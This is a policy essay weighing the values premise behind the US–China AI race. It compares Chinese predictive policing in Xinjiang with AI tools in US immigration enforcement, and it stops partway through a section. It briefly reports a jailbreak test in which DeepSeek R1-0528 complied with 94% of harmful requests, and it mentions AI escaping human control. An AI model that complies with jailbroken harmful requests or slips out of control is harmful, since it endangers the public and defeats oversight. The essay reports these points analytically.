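# Does it matter which state wins the AI race? How democracies and autocracies use AI

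## Why many hold that it matters who wins the AI race

According to the race argument, a state should build advanced AI as fast as it can because a rival would otherwise lead. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. Much of the literature calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Proponents of the race argument usually have the United States and China in mind, and they rarely appeal to national interest alone. They add that the whole world would fare better under an American lead because the United States is a democracy and China is not. This is the values premise, the idea that outcomes depend on the winner's political values and institutions.

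### Anthropic's case

The fullest recent statement of this view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic released it on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026). Reporters at China's Science and Technology Daily called the paper ill-timed in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), and complained that Anthropic had urged Washington to slow Chinese AI instead of urging cooperation.

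Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, enforce harsh policies on ethnic minorities, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen the army. Its main example is the Xinjiang region, where it says state security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a scale that human staff alone could not reach. It adds that China exports such tools to other autocrats, and that its army buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

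Anthropic argues from this conduct that elected governments should shape the norms for AI. It says the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape those norms everywhere, and that the norms will help determine whether AI is safe and whose interests it serves. The company also expects powerful AI to free autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers.

The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its controls on chip exports and curbed distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use that lead to set rules for the most capable systems. In the other, Washington has done neither. Chinese models trail by a few months, the Chinese army's hackers have gained access to infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese models running in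 Huawei and Alibaba data centres give the CCP influence over a growing part of the world economy. Anthropic also cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software flaws without human help, and argues that the CCP could have used such a model to penetrate American infrastructure if a Chinese lab had built one first.

One argument that it matters who wins concerns safety testing and does not depend on regime type. Anthropic holds that a close race pushes companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and that Chinese labs test less to begin with. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation by 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a well-known jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared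 with 8% for the American models tested. The gap is wide, but it is a difference in laboratory practice that a Chinese lab could close without any change of government. It therefore supports an American lead for now but gives little support to the values premise. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the measures it proposes, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, so its factual claims need checking against sources with less at stake.

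The argument is older than the paper. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins its history in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim one official later judged to be a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". The race became official US policy in July 2025, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* committed the country to "global dominance" in AI. The argument has since been used against one of its own advocates. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability while still warning against leaving AI to authoritarian powers. Leavy (2026)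 replied with *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### Four steps

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A lead in advanced AI gives the leading state power over others.
2. The leader's values decide how it uses that power.
3. Democracies and autocracies use AI differently.
4. The difference is large, and it lasts.

People disagree about how much power a lead in AI would bring. Anthropic writes that a state can field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that general-purpose technologies have not spread that quickly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. A lead may also be short. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*,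 the Asia Society notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and estimates the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Both objections weaken if AI starts to improve itself quickly, since the leader could then get further ahead before anyone copied its advances. Ding accepts that this is possible but still expects companies and armies to need time to reorganise around the technology.

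Advocates are also vague about whom Chinese power would harm. Arjun Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, separates three fears: that China would overthrow Western governments, that its wealth and prestige would win other countries over to its model, and that the CCP would fortify itself so well that nobody could overthrow it. He reads most advocates as implying the first, and finds the evidence for it thin. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700, and China is the only nuclear power that promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first. Commenters pointed to Taiwan and to four wars that China has fought in its own neighbourhood since 1949. One added that a weak state's restraint is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Panickssery grants that this may be right, since a European in 1895 could have thought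 the United States harmless on the same grounds.

The leader's values determine how it uses its power only if it stays in charge of its AI. If control were lost, meaning that AI systems acted against human intentions and people could no longer stop them, Washington's values and Beijing's would be equally irrelevant. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why we should assume that the United States would still control AI strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Anthropic's version of the argument also assumes that technology carries its maker's politics abroad. Ding disputes this by quoting two scholars of internet governance, who note that the existing internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They expect a Chinese-style internet to add no more repression in countries whose governments have not already embraced it.

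The record of how governments already use AI bears mainly on the claims that democracies and autocracies use it differently and that the difference is large and lasting. The size of the difference matters because racing carries risks, above all to safety, that the benefit of a democratic win has to outweigh. That benefit is the value gap, or how much better the outcome would be if a democracy led than if an autocracy led. Advocates often treat the importance of AI as proof that the gap is big. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the reasoning: the more important AI will be, the more important it is that the free world gets it first. The inference holds if democracies stay democratic while they deploy the technology. If advanced AI would let any government entrench itself, its greater importance adds nothing to the case for one winner over the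 other.

### Democracies and autocracies

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides autocracies and democracies into two types each, based on how the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg grades countries' elections, rights and limits on rulers. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but lacks the fairness or the freedom of expression and association needed to meet the basic requirements of democracy. An electoral democracy meets those requirements and holds free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law.

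At the end of 2025 China was a closed autocracy, Russia and Hungary were electoral autocracies, and the United States, Britain and Israel were electoral democracies, though each of these three was close enough to the upper boundary that it might be a liberal democracy. The United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years. Nord and colleagues found that the measured strength of Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third that year, while elections held steady. This kind of gradual weakening, which political scientists call backsliding, complicates the values premise, because the political difference between the United States and China can change within the few years that advocates expect the race to last.

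### What "the winner's values" can mean

The phrase covers at least three things, and writers slide between them.

One reason people give is that leaders of different states have different aims. Anthropic, for example, warns of regimes that treat AI as an instrument of repression and domestic control. But a state's aims can change when its leaders do, in Beijing as well as in Washington. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that an American lead would hand control to whoever held power at that moment, and that nobody should confuse that person with "democracy".

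Courts, legislatures, elections, the press, firms and staff can also check leaders by stopping or reversing a government's use of AI. Anthropic relies on these checks when it says that elected governments should set the rules. This is the most defensible version of the values premise, because it does not assume that American leaders are better people than Chinese ones. But the checks have to work on AI in particular, including in police and military programmes that governments keep secret.

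Finally, people think the winner matters because of the values that developers train into the models. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Panickssery quotes, expects the winning nation's values "to be reflected in AI", and OpenAI has contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with the CCP's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". But a model's values are only loosely tied to the country it comes from. Ding points out that Perplexity, an American company, has offered a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that was trained further to remove the censorship. A secret police force could also use a model with liberal opinions to sort surveillance files.

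### Has anyone justified the assumption?

On LessWrong, where many participants worry about extinction from AI, Tomás B. (2025) asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (USG stands for the US government). Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, doubted the framing of a national race but assumed for the sake of the question that AGI will serve the interests of the great power that builds it. Tomás B. wrote that Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei seem to take it as an axiom that American AGI would be better, and asked whether anyone had written a justification and what life would be like under each system for someone who is not its citizen.

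The replies gave several reasons to prefer an American win. One commenter said that voters, a free press, the judiciary or nonprofits might stop an American who tried to concentrate power with an early AGI. The same commenter expected Chinese censorship to hide accidents and warning signs, as the CCP had suppressed information about the origins of COVID. A critic answered that leading labs publish little wherever they are. Another commenter asked where to find the Chinese counterparts of the OpenAI staff who resigned over safety, or of the Google employees who protested against military work. Others cited the repression in Xinjiang. One commenter instead trusted the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more evenly, to which someone replied that Xi Jinping openly opposes what he calls "welfarism". A commenter also argued that policy choices are seldom between American and Chinese AGI, and more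 often between Chinese AGI arriving 6 to 12 months after the American one and arriving 3 to 6 months after.

The argument about checks is serious, but these reasons come mostly from the general character of the two systems. Few of the commenters looked at what either government had done with AI. The LessWrong essay of June 2026 tried to, by comparing American conduct with the conduct that Anthropic lists. Its author rewrote Anthropic's sentence about the CCP to accuse the White House of using AI to hack foreign governments and assist in illegal wars. The author ended "much more ambivalent" about who should win, but still leaned towards the United States as a citizen of an allied country. The author also made an unusual argument in China's favour, that a party obsessed with keeping power might act sooner against an AI that threatened to escape human control, but conceded that the same party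 would probably punish a whistleblower who made the danger public.

How much the winner matters also depends on the standard used to judge outcomes. The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* judges mainly by welfare, and so finds some common objections to the CCP less decisive over the long term than they seem. It grants that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but in September 2026 judged the case that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world to be "more asserted than demonstrated".

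### Five questions for every case

A demonstration would need cases, and a fair comparison asks the same things of a Chinese police system as of an American one:

- Whom does the state target?
- On what legal basis does it act?
- At what scale?
- Who can object, and with what effect?
- Has anyone ever stopped or reversed the use?

The people a government targets are the best evidence of its aims, since the same software can search for people wanted for violent crime or for members of an ethnic minority. Scale also matters, because a scandal that affected a few dozen people should not count the same as a programme that covers millions. A legal basis proves little by itself, because autocracies pass laws too, and people may not be able to enforce those laws against the government. The most important questions are therefore whether people can object and whether objections lead to reversals,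 since a right to complain that has never changed an outcome is weak evidence of a working check.

The answers will be uneven because journalists, judges and legislators in open societies publish abuses that officials in closed ones can hide, a distortion known as visibility bias. A longer list of American failures than Chinese ones may therefore reflect only differences in access to records.

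## Predictive policing in Xinjiang

Anthropic's main example of autocratic AI is Xinjiang, a region in China's far northwest that is home to most of the country's 11 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. In 2014 the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign there against terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. From 2017 it detained hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, in what it called vocational training centres. Police chose many of them with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a predictive policing system, which uses software to flag people or places for police attention based on patterns in data.

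Outsiders know this system unusually well for a secret programme in a closed state because they have a copy of the app that officers carried, four internal bulletins about the platform and a spreadsheet of detainees, all from 2017 and 2018.

### From data to a flag

*China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a report by Human Rights Watch, examines the app. The New York advocacy group obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The app's digital certificate matched that of another product from the same developer, then a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC, and a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. Because the researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, they could reconstruct the forms, menus and alerts that officers saw, but not the central software that produced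 the alerts.

The platform drew on street cameras, some with facial recognition, and on "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also used data from checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card before filling up. Gates at some checkpoints copied identifiers from people's phones without their knowledge. Officials collected further information in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit households regularly, and the app prompted its users to enter each person's height, blood type, car, bank account and relatives. The platform linked all these records through the person's national identity number.

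The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. Some were defined by religious activity, such as unofficial imams, people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others were defined by everyday behaviour, such as having too many children, giving up a smartphone or seldom using the front door. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The platform raised alerts about anomalies, such as a phone dropping off the network or someone buying petrol for a car registered to another person. Suspicion extended to relatives, so an officer might have to investigate someone because a family member had a new phone number.

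The officer's part went roughly like this:

1. An alert arrived on the officer's phone with the person's details and the reason for the flag.
2. The officer visited or questioned the person and picked an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use the choices included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation".
3. The officer recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.
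4. When a checkpoint matched someone to a list, the app gave one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

The same app scored officers on how well they completed these tasks, so their superiors could see who was falling behind.

### From a flag to a camp

The bulletins show what happened to the people the platform flagged. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published them in November 2019 as part of the "China Cables", together with a secret manual for running the camps. In the manual, Xinjiang's security commission ordered staff to double-lock dormitory doors, award points for "ideological transformation" and keep detainees for at least a year.

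A chain of exiled Uyghurs had passed the files to the journalists. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* reports that several specialists judged them genuine, that former detainees corroborated the contents, and that two people who had seen the signature of Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, recognised it on the papers. Some of the specialists had conflicts of interest. One worked for a contractor to American intelligence agencies and another for a foundation devoted to the victims of communism. The UN human rights office separately assessed several Xinjiang leaks, including the China Cables. It judged a number of the documents highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and did not use any of them as the only source for a finding.

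The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017, and that local officials reported back on them.

| Outcome for the people flagged | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
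| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Missing from the listed outcomes | 419 | 2% |

The totals in the English text are slightly inconsistent, but not enough to change the overall picture. Officials took some measure against 18,485 people and sent 89% of them to a camp or a cell. If human investigators had really made the decisions, they would normally have cleared many people whom the tool had flagged by mistake, but the bulletin has no line for people who were cleared. Zhu wrote on the bulletin by hand that local leaders should intensify their checks.

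An order issued four days later concerned Zapya (Kuai Ya in Chinese), an app that lets phones exchange files without an internet connection. The Irish Times' *China Cables* notes that people could use it to swap terrorist material, but also to share religious texts or opinions about the party. According to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the platform had screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users and found 40,557 with "harmful tags", including 32 people said to have joined terrorist organisations. Officials had to investigate them one by one and report within three days. They were to send anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion to "concentrated training", which put the burden of proof on the suspect.

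Evidence on individual cases comes from the Aksu List, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia, an American government-funded broadcaster. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the list as close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official court blacklist, and 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. The same source had supplied recordings whose embedded coordinates pointed to a known camp. A search for 20 people with listed crimes in a database of published court verdicts found nothing, but the database is far from complete.

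The best confirmation came when Human Rights Watch phoned a foreign number in the entry for a woman it calls Ms. T, and her sister answered. The platform had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from that number in March 2017. The entry gave the length of the calls to the second.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining only about 10% of the people on the list, and did not accuse even these people of planning or supporting violence. About four in five of that group were listed because they were related to someone else under suspicion. The list also includes a man who had studied the Quran in the 1980s and a woman who had once spent a night in Hotan.

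### How much of the harm was the software's?

Human Rights Watch examined the app's code and found that much of the system appeared to work by simple conditional rules, such as flagging a driver for investigation if they were not the vehicle's registered owner. It is unknown whether the central servers ran anything more advanced, though James Mulvenon, one of the specialists who authenticated the cables, described the platform to ICIJ as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement.

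Officials still decided what to do with each person. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command told prefectures to weigh the number and seriousness of a person's tags, then choose criminal detention, a camp, interrogation or surveillance. Treatment also depended on a person's status. A civil servant whose check found no problem could settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee, while students without a problem received "criticism and education guidance".

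Arrest quotas caused much of the harm, and they required no software. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that officers at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos, took part in riots or funded an armed group. Then every locality received an arrest quota, and officers began arresting drunks, street fighters, people who quarrelled with neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them all of extremism. The official also said the workload made checks less careful. Officers asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?"), entered the answer and moved on, and in time they rarely marked anyone as suspicious. This is one anonymous interview, but it fits the complaint in Bulletin No. 14 about careless verification.

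Software explains the campaign's reach. No police force could have checked almost 1.9 million app users by hand against lists of imams, emigrants and former prisoners, or noticed four phone calls from a sister abroad. But the authorities chose to count a sister's call against someone, to build the camps, and to send people there on doubt alone. If officers had been required to release people unless they found evidence of a crime, the same alerts would have led mostly to pointless and intrusive visits. This supports the values premise, since the rulers' aims determined what the technology did.

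Anthropic also claims that AI allowed repression on a scale human staff could not have reached, which is partly right for these years. The platform widened the search, but it also required an enormous amount of labour, and tired or reluctant officers modestly limited it. The official said that colleagues cut corners out of conscience or exhaustion. More capable AI could do much of the questioning and form-filling, which would remove that limit.

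### Beijing's account and the UN's findings

The Chinese embassy in London called the cables "pure fabrication and fake news". It told the Guardian that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres "for the prevention of terrorism", where trainees studied Mandarin, law and job skills and could go home regularly. It said thousands of terrorist incidents had struck Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since the measures began. According to a 2019 government white paper, the authorities had arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014.

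Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities. Some Uyghurs also fought with armed groups in Syria. But the government controls information about violence in Xinjiang so tightly that outsiders cannot check its figures. Even if the attacks ended, that would not show that detaining people for their relatives' phone habits had stopped them.

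The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), examined Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and the leaks, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been detainees or staff in Xinjiang's facilities. It found the legal definitions of terrorism and extremism so vague that they could cover ordinary religious practice. Local authorities had circulated a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, including growing a big beard, suddenly giving up drinking and smoking, and resisting singing competitions. OHCHR concluded that such indicators do not necessarily show any risk of violence. The same objection applies to software that searches for similar signs.

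OHCHR also said allegations of torture in the centres were credible, according to the UN's summary, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *UN Assessment of Human Rights in Xinjiang, August 31, 2022* (2022). It said the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China's UN mission answered that the assessment was based on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

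### Since 2020

The system had begun to spread beyond Xinjiang before the leaks stopped. CETC, which built the Xinjiang platform, also built an IJOP system for almost $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with a large Hui Muslim minority, according to a January 2020 procurement document that Human Rights Watch found. Human Rights Watch had earlier noted that Xinjiang's systems share their basic design with those that police were planning across China. Economists have since found that local police in China buy more facial recognition after protests.

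The leaked records end in 2019, and there is much less evidence about the platform itself since then. It is unclear whether IJOP still runs under that name, but Beijing has never conceded that anything was wrong with it, so it is safer to assume that it or a successor is still running. There is also indirect evidence for this. Officials in Turpan had used IJOP data to select politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China, and *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, 2026) argues that state-imposed forced labour has intensified since 2022. However, the coalition is a campaign group, and its complaint concerns labour more than software.

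Newer research on Chinese policing focuses less on fixed rules and more on language models. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence ministry, reported that China was adding AI to policing, courts and prisons and developing language models to monitor communications in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. These efforts are separate from China's rules on what chatbots may tell the public.

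OpenAI has published some evidence of demand for AI surveillance tools. In February 2025 it announced that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug code for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests in the West. The users claimed to send the results to Chinese embassies. In October 2025 it described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. It is not publicly known whether anyone built the system. OpenAI's bans were a weak obstacle, since the monitoring tool appeared to run on a model from the American company Meta that anyone could download.

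### The five questions

The platform gathered data on everyone in Xinjiang, and most of the behaviours it flagged had no obvious connection to religion or ethnicity, but the people detained were Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch was confident that every person on the Aksu List was Uyghur, and the screening of Zapya counted Uyghur users specifically.

Chinese law gives police sweeping powers to collect data for counter-terrorism, but the detentions lacked a proper legal basis. OHCHR found that any authority handling a case could send a person to a centre, with no clear limit on the length of stay. Article 37 of the constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part.

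Authorities in Xinjiang held up to a million of the region's roughly 13 million Turkic Muslims in camps, and sent more than 15,000 people there from four prefectures in a single week.

People had almost no way to object, and detainees had no lawyer or trial. Alim, a former detainee, told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall after his release. He said police advised him to avoid public places because "they update the list every day." Another man, Ehmet, argued with his village police until he was desperate, and eventually got permission to leave the region. A few Chinese citizens elsewhere have sued the police over the collection of biometric data, with unclear results.

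No Chinese court, legislature or newspaper is known to have stopped or reversed the programme. The governor of Xinjiang acknowledged the centres in October 2018, after satellite images and witnesses had made them hard to deny, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated". If many people did go home, it was because the party, which had detained them, decided to release them.

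## AI in United States immigration enforcement

People in the United States, unlike people in Xinjiang, have repeatedly sued over the software that officers use to find and detain them. The American record therefore shows how well checks on AI work once a government has decided to use it widely.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arrests and deports non-citizens inside the country. Border Patrol agents from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, have joined operations in cities such as Chicago. Stephen Miller, President Trump's homeland security adviser, has named a target of 3,000 arrests a day. The agencies rely on software to find that many people.

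### From a database to an address

Palantir, an American data company, has worked for ICE since the Obama presidency. In April 2025 ICE awarded it $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS, with a prototype due that September, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). The platform ranks people for removal, tracks who leaves the country voluntarily and manages each case through to deportation. ICE says it prioritizes violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas. The American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* points out that it is unclear what data or criteria will identify a violent criminal.

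Officers in the field use another Palantir product, an app called ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting). It maps possible targets, opens a dossier on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. The addresses come from the health department and other agencies, according to a manual published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Much of the health data comes from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live.

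*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said the ELITE app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said recruits could use it before they had passed a full background check. DHS never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app.

ICE also buys data. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that the agency planned to pay LexisNexis, a data broker, millions of dollars for records to feed a Palantir system. ICE has also hired 13 companies for "skip tracing", which means locating people who have moved. In August 2026 a group of states sued to stop the Department of Transportation from sharing the personal data of 17 million commercial drivers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Demand for Commercial Driver License Data*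 (2026). DHS had issued a subpoena for the same data.

The closest American parallel to the Xinjiang platform is the Border Patrol's predictive policing, which covers citizens. Cushing's *Border patrol stories* describes a 404 Media investigation of September 2026 into units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass names to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

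### From a face to a name

Agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they meet. The app captures faces, contactless fingerprints and photographs of identity documents, according to DHS's inventory of its AI uses, which The Journalist's Resource quotes. DHS also confirmed in the inventory that the Japanese company NEC supplies the face-matching software.

404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports, based on manuals, that the app gives the agent a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and shows whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. The image database has since turned out to be larger than the manuals suggested, with more than 1.2 billion faces according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Cox told PBS that ICE maintains nobody can opt out of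 a scan.

Face recognition software produces a ranking of similar-looking people, so the rules for acting on a match matter as much as the software. The last known DHS policy forbids agents from using a match as the sole basis for enforcement. Privacy groups argued in a coalition letter hosted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) that ICE ignores this rule and treats a match as a definitive finding of immigration status.

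### One morning in Oregon

Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes a lawsuit that provides the fullest public account of these tools at work. One officer testified that the ELITE app was a map "kind of like Google Maps" of people with an "immigration nexus". That phrase could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include lawful immigrants who had since become citizens. The judge also noted testimony that the app's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

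In October 2025 ICE's Portland office directed a team to an apartment complex in Woodburn, a town with many farm workers. Agents read random number plates to a colleague, who checked the owners against a database. They followed a white van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. During the arrests that followed, an officer photographed a woman known in court as M-J-M-A- and searched for her face in Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The first search returned a "similar person", but the officer was unsure whether it was her. The second returned someone else.

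ICE arrested her and moved her to a detention centre in another state the same day. It released her within days, after her lawyers went to court.

The officers knew that the software was uncertain and went ahead anyway. An agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Arrest quotas made police careless in Xinjiang too, and in both places the quotas weakened the human review that is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

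### Posts and visas

ICE and the State Department also search what people write online. In 2018, after widespread outrage, DHS dropped a plan to monitor immigrants continuously with machine learning and hired General Dynamics to supply staff for the work instead (Sharma 2019, *The National Vetting Enterprise*). ICE revived the idea in 2025, when it bought a $5.7 million licence for Zignal Labs software that scans social media posts in bulk. It also drew up plans for nearly 30 contractors to search for leads around the clock.

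The State Department's programme has had more serious consequences for speech. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Staff called it "Catch and Revoke". Department officials decide whether to revoke a visa, and ICE may then arrest the holder. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that month that he had revoked perhaps 300 visas. By January 2026 the department had revoked more than 100,000 visas of all kinds, including about 8,000 held by students. Most of these revocations had nothing to do with speech, and common reasons included overstaying and trouble with the police. The department has not disclosed how many cases began with software.

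Evidence from a trial in Boston in July 2025 suggests that people did much of the selecting in the political cases. A senior DHS investigator testified that analysts reviewed a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel, and wrote 100 to 200 reports. One of the students arrested was Rümeysa Öztürk of Tufts University, who had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. ICE held her for more than six weeks. AI may have contributed little to this programme beyond speed, and the alarming part was the government's decision to treat opinions as grounds for deportation.

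In October 2026 ICE cancelled a $5 million to $10 million competition for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system to Palantir without one. A 2022 audit of the same records was still unresolved (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*).

### Whom the state targets

Most targets of US immigration enforcement are non-citizens, and many have no legal right to stay. Removing people without that right is an ordinary function of government, unlike detaining Uyghurs for their relatives' phone calls. But the AI tools used in enforcement also affect people well outside this group.

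By October 2025, ProPublica had counted more than 170 U.S. citizens whom immigration agents had held at raids and protests, though software did not necessarily play a part in each case. In a video described by Michigan Public (2025), a 16-year-old boy tells agents that he is a citizen but has no identification. One officer asks, "Can you do facial?", and another points a phone at the boy. It is not clear which app the officer was using.

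Agents have also identified people who watch them. A Minneapolis woman who observes ICE operations said officers had called her by her wife's name (Michigan Public, *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web*, 2026). The car she drives is registered to her wife, and privacy advocates suspect that agents look up number plates. Maine court records show that CBP can use ICE's files on people in its border checks (Kimery, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, 2026).

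### The legal basis and the government's defence

The government has legal authority for much of this enforcement. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, officers may question people they believe to be non-citizens. They may also arrest someone without a warrant if that person is in the country illegally and likely to escape before the officers can get one. The act also lets the Secretary of State revoke a visa at any time. Federal law allows DHS to obtain address records from other agencies, and in December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, accepted that ICE could have basic Medicaid details about immigrants without lawful status.

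DHS also defends the software, telling NPR that Mobile Fortify does not scrape social media or use publicly available data. On arrests, government lawyers in Oregon pointed to a January 2026 memo in which Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, told agents to assess and record, for every warrantless arrest, whether the person was likely to escape. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what agents had been doing. ICE denied any pattern of unlawful arrests, but the judge found that the evidence contradicted this (Dinan, 2026).

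Human review is the weaker of the two safeguards. It protects people if the reviewer has the time and incentive to reject a lead, and a team with a daily arrest target has little of either. Automated scores can also reinforce earlier decisions. Lawfare describes a risk algorithm for people under supervision that took into account how closely officials already monitored them, so close monitoring helped to justify even closer monitoring.

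### The scale

In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago alleged that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times since its launch around June 2025. There is no public count of how many scans identified the wrong person. ICE held about 70,000 people in detention in early 2026, far fewer than the camps in Xinjiang held, though the United States has about 13 times Xinjiang's population.

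The surveillance covers far more people than the arrests do. ICE received Medicaid files on millions of people, and face scans may soon become more common. In June 2026 the Immigration Policy Tracking Project recorded a plan to give ICE's face recognition app to local police, which would let thousands more officers use it.

### Who can object

People affected by the system have lawyers, and courts hear their cases. M-J-M-A- filed her petition on the day of her arrest, and officers had to produce records and testify. States can also sue, and journalists have obtained internal manuals.

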